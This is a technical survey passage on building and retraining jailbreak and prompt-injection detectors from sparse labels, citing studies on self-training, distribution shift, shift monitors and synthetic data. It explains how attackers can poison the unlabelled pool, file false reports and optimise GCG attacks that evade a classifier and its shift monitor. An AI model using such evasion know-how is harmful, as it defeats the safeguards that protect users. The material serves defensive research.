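Nearly all the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues kept were templates with no harmful request in them, so they added a different one to each template to stop detectors from memorising common phrases. This may introduce another bias, because every attack then contains an explicit harmful question and few of the benign prompts do. A detector could do well partly by recognising such questions.

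The data that Piet and colleagues took as benign also contained errors. These prompts came from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers ran each prompt through a language model, used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag toxic replies, and read all 1,200 prompts whose replies it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks, which is a minimum because any jailbreak that failed against that model, or whose reply the tool missed, would still be in the data.

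The 54 mislabelled jailbreaks are only about 0.3% of the roughly 19,700 prompts, but they are enough to distort results at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector can flag only about 20 benign prompts. If the 54 jailbreaks had kept their benign labels, a detector that caught them all would have had a measured false positive rate of at least 0.27%, and one that missed them would have looked better.

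### Disagreement and automatic labels

The JailbreakHub labels changed largely because the definition did, but reviewers who share a definition also disagree. In the OpenAI study described earlier, clinicians agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. If every case had a right answer, and the clinicians were equally reliable and made mistakes independently, each would have been wrong 13% to 18% of the time.

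Suppose reviewers with a 13% error rate read the 1,949 prompts flagged by a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. They would label about 826 of the 950 attacks and about 130 of the 999 benign prompts as malicious, so 14% of the confirmed set would be benign. A majority vote of three reviewers would cut both the error rate and the benign share of the confirmed set to about 5%.

That calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three mistake a security tester's question for an attack, the majority vote will be wrong too. The individual votes are worth keeping because a prompt that splits the reviewers is a different kind of example from one on which they agree. Kumagai and colleagues' method uses such votes as confidence scores.

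Automatic labels have the same weakness to a greater degree. A language model that labels a million prompts repeats the same mistake on every prompt of a given kind, so its errors depend on the input and do not average out. An automatic signal can also be far from the label a developer wants. In the WildChat check, only 54 of the 1,200 prompts with flagged replies (4.5%) were jailbreaks. The moderation tool was built to detect toxic text, not jailbreaks, so many of its other flags may have been correct. Still, using the flags as confirmed positives would have made more than 95% of the set wrong. Piet and colleagues used them to decide what to read, which is much safer.

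### Deliberate poisoning of the pool

Anyone who can send prompts to a service can add to its unlabelled pool, so an attacker can deliberately distort the training data without making any label wrong. The stock phrase in the earlier example appeared in 60 prompts, 50 of them attacks. If an attacker sends 10,000 harmless prompts containing it, the chance that a prompt with the phrase is malicious drops from 83% to 0.5%, and a detector trained on the new pool will mostly ignore the phrase.

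Attackers can use the same approach to cause false alarms. They can word attacks to resemble the ordinary requests of some group of users, so that once the attacks are confirmed, the detector learns to block that group's requests. If outsiders can report jailbreaks, attackers can also submit harmless prompts as attacks, which adds wrong labels to the small set where each label has the most influence.

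Self-training can pass on a detector's errors, because prompts that the current detector scores as safe become benign training examples for the next one. A large batch of unusual but harmless prompts could mislead a detector such as VLMGuard, which uses the directions in which a pool of prompts varies most. An attacker can also shift prevalence estimates by changing how common certain prompts are.

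Limiting each source's contribution makes poisoning harder. If the 10,000 prompts came from ten accounts and the developer kept at most 20 from each, the phrase would appear in 260 prompts, and a prompt containing it would have a 19% chance of being malicious instead of 0.5%. An attacker with thousands of accounts could get around this limit, so a developer should also test each retrained detector on a fixed set of confirmed attacks and reject any update that misses attacks the old detector caught. That set must stay out of the retraining data, and the test protects only against losing the ability to detect attacks in the set.

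Piet and colleagues' success with self-training offers little reassurance here. When they report that it did not poison their model, they mean that the model's own errors did not build up as jailbreaks gradually changed. They assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not adapt their jailbreaks to evade it.

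## What happens when attacks and ordinary use change?

All the methods so far learn from a service's past traffic and assume that future traffic will be similar. It can differ in three ways. The prevalence π rises when a jailbreak spreads on social media. Benign use, p₋, changes when a school term starts or the service adds a feature. Attacks, p₊, change when an old technique stops working. Distribution shift is the term for any such difference between training data and live data.

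When only the share of prompts that are attacks changes, the detector's ranking, recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision changes and its probabilities become wrong. A change in benign use alters the false positive rate, and a change in the attacks themselves usually lowers recall. The table gives an example with a million prompts and a detector that starts with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate.

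| What changes | Attacks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (1,000 attacks) | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Attacks double | 1,900 | 998 | 66% |
| Attacks halve | 475 | 1,000 | 32% |
| Benign prompts that trigger the detector double | 950 | 1,998 | 32% |
| Half the attackers switch to a method it misses | 475 | 999 | 32% |

A developer who reads the flagged prompts can recognise the surge in false alarms, because the queue is longer and its precision is lower. But the queue looks the same whether half the attackers have given up or half have found a way past the detector. Among the unflagged prompts, which nobody reads, about one in 1,900 is an attack if half the attackers have found a way past, compared with one in 40,000 if half have given up.

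### Adjusting scores for a new prevalence

A change in prevalence is the easiest to repair. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the prevalence moves from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose a prompt had a 50% chance of being malicious when 0.1% of traffic was malicious. If the prevalence rises to 1%, the odds go up about tenfold and the chance becomes 91%. If it drops to 0.01%, the chance becomes 9%. The developer can also move the threshold instead of adjusting the scores. At the new prevalence of 1%, a prompt with an old score of 9% is as likely to be malicious as benign. Both methods only work if the scores are real probabilities, so a developer who treated the unlabelled pool as benign in training must first divide the scores by the label frequency c.

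The developer also needs the new prevalence. If recall r and the false positive rate f have not changed, the flagged share of traffic gives it:

π′ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

If the flagged share rises from 0.195% to 0.29%, the formula gives a new prevalence of 0.2%. But a doubling of benign false alarms also raises the flagged share to about 0.29%, and the formula would then wrongly show that attacks had doubled. Reading a hundred flagged prompts is usually enough to tell the two cases apart, since about 66 would be attacks if attacks had doubled and about 32 if false alarms had.

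Some services instead move the threshold automatically to keep the flagged share constant. This protects reviewers from a surge of harmless prompts, but it works badly when attacks surge. If attacks double, a service that holds the queue at 1,949 prompts has to let through about 950 that the old threshold would have flagged, including some attacks.

### New attacks against a steady background

When only benign use changes, the confirmed attacks still represent current attacks, so the developer can retrain on them and on recent unlabelled traffic with any of the standard methods. Changes in the attacks are harder to handle, because the confirmed examples no longer look like the attacks that the detector has to find.

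In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020), Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that a detector can learn new attacks without new labels, however different they are from the old ones, as long as benign inputs keep the same distribution. Training needs confirmed attacks from the old period and an unlabelled pool from each period. Subtracting the attacks' share from the old pool estimates the benign distribution, and subtracting the benign share from the new pool estimates the distribution of new attacks.

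1. Subtracting the old attacks' share from the old pool, as the corrected risk estimators do, leaves the benign inputs: (1 − π_old) · p₋(x) = p_old(x) − π_old · p₊old(x).
2. The new pool is a mixture of new attacks and the same benign inputs. Subtracting the benign share leaves the new attacks: π_new · p₊new(x) = p_new(x) − (1 − π_new) · p₋(x).

Suppose a new kind of prompt appears 10 times in a million old prompts and 400 times in a million new ones, and none of the old confirmed attacks was of this kind. If the 10 old prompts were benign and benign use has not changed, about 390 of the 400 new prompts are attacks, so a new prompt of this kind has a 97.5% chance of being malicious.

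The first subtraction is needed even though the old pool is 99.9% benign, because it keeps attacks that appear in both pools on the malicious side. Without it, the classifier would compare the two pools and find only what has changed. If an old jailbreak appeared 100 times in each pool, the classifier would treat it as ordinary traffic.

In practice, Hammoudeh and Lowd train two classifiers. The first separates the confirmed attacks from the old pool with a corrected risk estimator and gives each old prompt a probability of being benign. Weighting the old pool by these probabilities, divided by 1 − π_old, produces a stand-in for a labelled benign set. The second classifier trains on this stand-in and the new pool by minimising

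|average loss on the new pool, counted as malicious − (1 − π_new) · average loss on the stand-in, counted as malicious| + (1 − π_new) · average loss on the stand-in, counted as benign.

The part between the absolute value bars estimates the loss on new attacks. That loss cannot be negative, but the estimate can be. Kiryo and colleagues' cut-off at zero needs a special training procedure, whereas the absolute value penalises a negative estimate directly, so ordinary training software works. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried two variants. One reuses the old confirmed attacks in the second step, which helps if some old techniques are still in use. The other combines both subtractions in a single estimator, which avoids passing errors from one classifier to the next but is harder to optimise. One of the two-step versions did best on almost every shifted task.

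One test used handwritten digits, with 0 and 2 as the benign class, 1 and 3 as the old attacks and 5 and 7 as the new ones. The basic two-step method misclassified 3.1% of images, the ordinary non-negative estimator 30.9%, and a classifier with correct labels for the new data 1.1%. The new methods did worse than the ordinary estimator when nothing had changed. On a task with the same positive digits in both periods, they had error rates of 10% to 12%, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary estimator.

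### When benign use changes too

If both classes can change in any way, learning is impossible without more data or assumptions, because the new pool alone is not enough to tell which of its unfamiliar inputs are malicious. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a milder case with spam filters, training on email from 2005 and testing on email from 2007. Spam had changed, and so had legitimate mail, which came mostly from the company Enron in the first set and from a university server in the second. Their three methods misclassified 25% to 33% of messages, depending on the method and the share of spam in the old pool, compared with about 41% for the ordinary estimator and 0.6% for a classifier with labels for the new mail. The methods improved on the ordinary estimator, but their error rates were still too high for a usable spam filter.

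Half of the test mail was spam, so these tests greatly understate how sensitive the method is to benign change when attacks are rare. In chat traffic, the second subtraction removes 99.9% of the pool, and the method treats the rest as attacks. Suppose homework questions about computer security rise from 5,000 to 7,000 per million prompts at the start of a term. The subtraction would leave 2,000 homework questions per million prompts as apparent attacks, twice the number of real ones. The method therefore works only if ordinary use stays constant to within a fraction of 0.1% of traffic, which is unlikely from one month to the next.

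More recent theory deals with the opposite problem, in which the attacks are current and the pool is imperfect. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, assume that the confirmed positives are a fair sample of live attacks, while the unlabelled data come from some other distribution D instead of live traffic D*. The two must satisfy, for every set S of inputs,

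D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. In words, nothing common in live traffic may be too rare in the pool. If half the pool is live traffic and the other half is unrelated text, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, and a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of live traffic makes up at least 0.5% of the pool. The condition fails if users start sending a kind of prompt that the pool does not contain at all.

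Under this condition, treating the pool as benign and minimising the error can lead to a classifier far from the best one, even with unlimited data. Lee and colleagues instead look for the classifier that flags the fewest pool inputs while still flagging nearly all the confirmed positives. The pool may contain many inputs from regions where live traffic has none, and these can distort the choice of classifier, so they repeat the search, each time keeping only the pool inputs from the region where the previous classifier might have done badly. The final detector flags an input only if every classifier in the series flags it.

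Their theorem guarantees an error of at most ε if the numbers of positives and pool inputs are on the order of V/(εσ)^(2q), where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. In the running example, flagging nothing gives an error of 0.001, so ε has to be smaller than that. Even at ε = 0.001, with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the bound is about four million confirmed attacks per unit of V. An extra assumption, that the pool does not overrepresent any kind of input too much either, reduces the dependence on ε to 1/ε, or roughly a thousand per unit. These are upper bounds, so less data may be enough. The theory also assumes that every input is either always malicious or always benign, which excludes the ambiguous requests that give reviewers the most trouble.

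The amount of computation needed is a separate obstacle. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) studies the same problem for a pool that follows a multidimensional bell curve. It measures difficulty by how many moments (averages, variances and so on) the positives can share with the pool, and uses that number to derive algorithms and lower bounds on computation.

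### Ten months of jailbreaks

The most direct evidence on changing jailbreaks comes from Piet and colleagues' JailbreaksOverTime data set, which contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are the relabelled prompts described earlier. The other 3,000 come from a website where users uploaded and voted on jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site, estimated each jailbreak's votes on each day, and drew ten jailbreaks a day. On average, half of the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest trends.

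The changes over time are therefore partly simulated. The site supplied only 76 templates, so each appears about 40 times on average, with a different harmful question each time. In most weeks, many of the attacks reused templates that the detector had already processed.

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on the first month of human-labelled data, then compared three approaches. They left one detector unchanged. They retrained another every week on all the data so far, with a correct label for every prompt. They also retrained the third every week, but on labels that the previous week's detector had assigned. The table gives recall and its variation over ten runs.

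| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% ± 2.0 | 95.8% ± 2.0 |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |

The detector's own labels were as good as human ones. The fixed detector got worse slowly, missing 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so each week's attacks were similar enough to the last week's for the old detector to label them correctly.

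### What broke the retraining

Other settings removed the benefit of self-training. The detectors in the first four rows of the table have a false positive rate of 0.3%, and those in the last four have a rate of 1%.

| Setting | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
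| One week, monthly retraining | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| One week, retraining every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |
| One month, weekly, only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | – | 97.8% |
| One month, weekly, only the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | – | 96.8% |
| Frozen model with a small trained head | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| Model a third of the size | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

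With one week of initial labels, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Human labels fixed the problem in every setting where Piet and colleagues tried them, so the detector's own labels were the cause. The clearest case is the frozen model, which had the best recall in the study with human labels but did slightly worse with its own labels than with no retraining.

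Training on only the most uncertain inputs is a sensible way to save effort when people supply the labels. It is a poor choice for self-training, because the detector is most likely to mislabel the inputs it is least sure about.

Piet and colleagues ran each of these variations only once, and the fixed detector's recall varied by about 2 points between runs in the main experiment. Differences of half a point between a self-trained detector and a fixed one may therefore be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 4-point gaps between detectors trained on human labels and those trained on their own labels.

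The study's test favoured the detector in two ways. First, jailbreaks made up 17% of the data. At that prevalence, if a detector has 95.8% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, 99.5% of the prompts it labels malicious are jailbreaks. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only 49% would be. Nobody has repeated the experiment with these data at a realistic prevalence, although that would only require removing most of the jailbreaks or adding benign prompts. Second, no attacker adapted to the detector, because it did not yet exist in 2023, when people were changing their jailbreaks to get past the chatbots of the time.

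### Attacks unlike the training data

Piet and colleagues also tested the self-trained detector on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Neither kind of attack was in the detector's training data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. Retraining the detector weekly on its own labels would not help much, because it would label most of these attacks benign.

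A second system, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It checks what a prompt makes a model do, regardless of the prompt's wording.

1. A moderation tool checks the main model's answer. If the answer is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm, into the surrounding text and sends the results to a small model.
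4. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the surrounding text is a working jailbreak.

The last step removes prompts that drew a harmful answer for some other reason, such as a long violent story, because the model tends to give those prompts the same kind of answer whatever the new request is. Many of the misses happened because the second step could not separate the request from text that was partly gibberish.

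On the main data, the monitor caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreaks, at a 1% false positive rate. That rate means about 10,000 false alarms per million benign prompts, too many for blocking and probably for retraining on flagged prompts without review. But the monitor complements the detector well as a source of leads for human reviewers. Among the jailbreaks that the detector missed, 57% drew a harmful answer, and the monitor caught three-quarters of those. Reviewers can add the jailbreaks they confirm to the training set, which gives the detector examples it could not have labelled itself.

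### Guardrails that update themselves

Several newer systems try to automate this. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues first tested a fixed detector, an 8-billion-parameter version of the widely used open model Llama Guard. It caught 72% of 100 harmful requests, but when they rewrote the requests in three ways, it caught only 50%, 20% and 12%. They built a smaller detector, with 137 million parameters, that also measures how far each prompt's internal representation is from those of its safe and unsafe training prompts. A prompt that is far from both counts as unfamiliar and triggers a small update to the model.

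Yang and colleagues tested the detector on ten kinds of jailbreak, and it flagged about 95% of the disguised prompts as unfamiliar. It usually needed two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best recall on a new kind. Its F score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%. After being updated on all ten kinds in turn, a single model caught every held-out attack.

These updates used only the 992 jailbreaks that the system had correctly recognised as unfamiliar, so no unusual but harmless prompts reached the training step. One of the ten kinds of jailbreak consisted of harmful requests translated into Zulu, but the data included no harmless requests in Zulu, so a detector could score 100% on that kind by blocking everything written in the language. The reported precision implies that the system also marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. In a million prompts containing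 1,000 attacks, that rate would trigger about 35,000 updates on ordinary prompts and at most 1,000 on attacks. The published results give little evidence of how such updates would affect the detector.

Later systems differ in how much of the updating they automate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for newly published jailbreak research and adds it to its knowledge bases, along with feedback from its own decisions, without human intervention. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail already in production. A companion system monitors live traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the guardrail does not cover, and it starts an update only after a failure is confirmed. The guardrail went through six such updates. Waiting for confirmation is slower, but it prevents a burst of unusual but harmless traffic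 from triggering retraining.

### Noticing a shift

A developer who does not retrain continuously needs a way to notice when traffic changes. The usual method compares recent classifier scores with older ones, which requires no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four safety classifiers. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and that of a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a level that unchanged traffic rarely reaches.

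The monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of 800 runs covering five kinds of shift. With the smaller window, the alarm came after about 40 prompts on average. An alarm counted as valid if it came after the change began and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without the change. But in these runs the stream switched abruptly from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong points out that the alarms detect a constructed change in scores and do not show that the classifier has become less accurate.

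Gradual or partial changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation, the monitor detected new inputs 80% of the time only when they made up at least 20% of traffic. Another method, CUSUM, adds up small deviations over a long period. It detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts, but two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it stays reliable when benign traffic is varied.

Even 4% is 40 times the prevalence in the running example. If attacks double from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the gap between the old and new score distributions is at most 0.1 percentage points, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs close to two million prompts to detect a gap that small. The number of flagged prompts is a better signal for rare attacks. In 50,000 prompts, that number would rise from about 97 to about 145, an increase well beyond the normal variation of about 10.

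Changes in ordinary use can cause more false alarms. When Leong combined ordinary prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code, the monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. The developer therefore needs a sample of the service's own traffic for reference, because the benign prompts used in training may not be a substitute.

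Deliberate evasion can hide the change altogether. Leong tested 22 attacks that GCG had optimised to make one of the classifiers score harmful prompts as safe. That classifier scored them like benign prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The same attacks scored high on Llama Guard, which they had not targeted, and its monitor raised the alarm in 14 of 40 runs. This kind of monitor can only detect attacks that change the classifier's scores, and attacks that evade the classifier often don't change them.

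A developer could also train a classifier to find the new inputs, using old data as the labelled class and current traffic as the unlabelled pool. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) similarly apply positive-unlabelled learning to shifted images in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. They found that standard methods become unstable because old and shifted images overlap so much, so they search for shifted images among near neighbours instead.

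**Recalibrating after an alarm.** After the monitor raises an alarm, the developer may want to correct the classifier's decisions before new labels arrive. Leong tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to give each input a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. The system abstains if the set contains both "malicious" and "benign", or neither. After a shift, the old labelled examples no longer represent current traffic, so the method gives more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. A small classifier estimates the weights by learning to separate old inputs from new ones.

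For three of the four safety classifiers, this step failed without an error message. Each input's representation had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the small classifier could separate the old and new inputs perfectly and scored every old example as unlike the new ones. Every weight fell to its minimum, and because the weights were all equal, they made no correction. On new jailbreaks, Llama Guard's prediction sets contained the correct label only 55.5% of the time. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised this to 88.5% and raised another classifier's figure from 69.0% to 89.5%. At 128 dimensions, both failed again.

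Leong tested the compression on only one kind of shift, in which the old labelled examples were all benign and the new inputs were all harmful. Reweighting benign examples cannot teach a system what a new attack looks like, so the better figures may come more from wider label sets than from better classification. Leong did not measure how often the system abstained.

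## When is it better to generate or buy labels instead?

All the methods so far are meant to get more out of the confirmed attacks and the unlabelled pool. A developer can also have a language model write new examples or label the logs, or pay people to read well-chosen prompts. These options are now cheap enough that a developer should estimate their cost before fitting a positive-unlabelled model.

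### Writing examples from a policy

The first version of Anthropic's current defence used neither confirmed attacks nor customer logs for training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring and producing certain agents, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and cleaning products. The rest is mostly automatic:

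1. A model trained without refusals writes requests for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.
2. Software translates and paraphrases the text and applies known jailbreak techniques, singly or in combination.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known techniques writes further attacks.
4. The developers add ordinary requests collected from contractors, then fine-tune one classifier for inputs and one for outputs.

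To cover a new kind of harm, the team edits the constitution and reruns the process. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of allowed content was essential for limiting false refusals.

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on attacks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons, discarding any attack that failed even against a model without refusals. The guarded model blocked over 95% of 5,681 held-out attempts, which used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thresholds were set to catch as many of the team's own test jailbreaks as possible within limits on false alarms, which probably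 inflates the 95% figure a little.

Their classifiers, fine-tuned from a small model, also blocked more attacks, refused fewer real requests and cost less than a larger model prompted to act as a judge, even when the judge had 32 examples in its prompt.

**The gap between synthetic and real attacks.** The held-out attacks were new to the classifiers, but the same team had assembled them, and outside attackers found other weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past the first version. One scattered a request through a longer harmless text, and the other had the model disguise its answer. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The team's fix was a classifier that reads the question and the answer together, but it still trains on synthetic data. Testers found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system. This is encouraging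 but weak evidence of improvement, because the old rate would predict about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of real traffic could improve the classifiers.

Other detectors show a much larger gap. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. The detector monitors parts of the model's attention mechanism that its designers selected using synthetic data. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on a set of simple one-turn attacks but 0.57, little better than chance, on a test with AI agents. A second detector fitted to the same synthetic data scored only 0.05 higher on the agent test.

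The most direct measurement of what real labels add comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation tool. OpenAI trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, another on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled examples from its own traffic. The table shows each model's area under the precision–recall curve on live traffic.

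| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Labelled traffic added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The language models that wrote the synthetic text were far weaker than today's, so the results in the middle column would probably be better now. The quality of the synthetic text matters as much as its quantity. Markov and colleagues' classifier got worse when they added twice as much machine-written text as they had labelled data and labelled each text as whatever its prompt had asked for. They found synthetic text most useful at the start, when they had no examples of a category.

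### Turning one attack into a thousand

A developer with a few confirmed attacks can use a language model to generate more like them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, a language model summarised how an example worked and wrote 1,000 attacks in the same style with different harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on ordinary prompts.

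With one example per strategy, the share of attacks that succeeded fell more than 240-fold. It fell more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies, which were meant to imitate attackers adapting. Across both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set of variants. About 40% fewer attacks succeeded when the strongest available model wrote the variants than when the weakest did.

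Another defence used text-matching rules that a model wrote for each attack. It takes less computing and did nearly as well on the original strategies, but much worse on the altered ones. All of these defences depend on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check of the model's answers would reveal it, and warn that responding quickly is not enough where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

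The 2024 experiment used attacks from a software toolkit. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports on a similar method in a commercial product, the guardrail of the Chinese security company Sangfor. For each new jailbreak technique, staff supply at least 30 examples. A model turns these into rewriting rules and applies them to plain harmful and harmless requests, producing about 4,000 labelled prompts. The harmless half trains the guardrail not to treat the unusual form itself as a sign of attack.

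That half was badly needed for attacks framed as role-play. The old guardrail caught 97.4% of them but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless role-play in the test. After the update, it caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7%. The old guardrail also missed most cases in a new category of harm, help with gambling, where the update raised recall from 42.6% to 98.9%. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-writing models handled poorly.

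Deliberately written examples can help a classifier catch harmful prompts that a self-updating detector misses. Sangfor's guardrail was compared with AdaptiveGuard, the self-updating detector of Yang and colleagues, and one new category consisted of misinformation in ordinary wording. These prompts did not look unfamiliar, so AdaptiveGuard never updated itself, and its F score was 0.19. Sangfor's guardrail scored 0.99 after training on examples written for that category.

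### A language model as annotator

A strong language model can also label real inputs to train a small classifier. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared this with human labelling for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Each label cost about 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2 and 8.3 cents from crowd workers.

For one small classifier, training on 3,800 human labels that cost $316 gave an average F score over the two classes of 0.726. Training on the model's labels for 24,774 comments, which cost $28, gave 0.771. The model's larger set of labels gave higher scores with three of the four small classifiers tested and a lower score with the fourth. When both sources supplied 3,800 labels, the scores were nearly equal on three classifiers, so the gain came largely from having more labels.

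The wording of the task mattered. Hakimi and colleagues asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With one combined question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that mentioned immigration in an angry tone. For attacks, the equivalent might be to ask separately what the prompt requests and whether the policy forbids it.

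Errors in model labels are hard to find afterwards. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A team that sends only low-confidence cases to reviewers would therefore miss more mistakes with GPT-5.2's labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that discarding uncertain labels and combining several labels per text recovered only 60% to 75% of the performance lost by not having correct labels.

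One precaution is to choose the language model that labels the data by comparing its labels with people's. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a small multilingual moderation model, compared six language models with six human annotators and used the three that agreed best with the humans as labellers. The resulting classifier had an F score of 0.88 on Chinese text and 0.67 on Tamil.

When attacks are rare, a model labelling raw traffic can produce far more false attack labels than true ones. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 comments about immigration, which another model had already filtered from 277,902. GPT-5.2 called 22% of them hostile, and crowd workers agreed with 61% of the hostile labels they checked. If that rate held throughout the filtered set, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged about a tenth of the harmless comments. The same error rate on a million chat prompts containing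 1,000 attacks would produce about 100,000 false labels. Jailbreaks are often clearer cases than hostility, but even a 1% false positive rate would produce about ten false labels per attack.

Longer text costs more to label. The median TikTok comment had 14 words, while Sharma and colleagues measured an average of 19,323 tokens (word fragments) of input per exchange in Anthropic's traffic. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, labelling a million such exchanges would cost about $19,000. Savings also vary by medium. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) puts the cost per video of a commercial model at a third to a half of the cost of a human label, and that of a model run on the company's own machines at 7%. Sharing the work between people and the company's own model saved 25% to 79%, depending on the type of violation.

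**Training on labels known to be wrong.** Instead of trusting the judge, a developer can treat its two piles of prompts as mixtures. Let a be the share of real attacks in the pile it calls malicious and b the share in the other. If the judge's errors are random within each class, inputs in the two piles have the distributions

pₘ = a·p₊ + (1 − a)·p₋ and p_b = b·p₊ + (1 − b)·p₋,

and solving for the attacks gives

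p₊ = [(1 − b)·pₘ − (1 − a)·p_b] / (a − b).

Positive-unlabelled learning is the special case a = 1, where every example in the first pile is an attack. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) handles the general case. It estimates both shares from the data, trains a classifier that allows for them, and repeats with the improved labels. For a judge with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a is 8.7% on the example traffic. Reading a few hundred flagged prompts would be enough to estimate it. With a this small, dividing by a − b magnifies every sampling error about 11-fold. Like the earlier loss correction, the method also assumes that the judge's errors are random, which they seldom are.

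### Choosing what people read

In active learning, people label the inputs likely to improve the classifier most. In each round of Markov and colleagues' version, a model scored 500,000 inputs from production traffic. People then labelled about 2,000 of them, some chosen at random, some for scoring above a threshold, and some for scoring close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

About 40% of the chosen inputs broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Hateful threats, the rarest category, rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from fewer than one example to about 13 in a batch of 2,000. After three rounds, the classifier was better in every category than one trained on the same number of random inputs.

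Hakimi and colleagues found almost no such advantage. None of their four selection strategies reliably beat random choice, whether people or models supplied the labels. The results do not conflict, because active learning helps when positives are rare. About a fifth of Hakimi's filtered pool was already positive, so any random batch contained plenty of positive examples.

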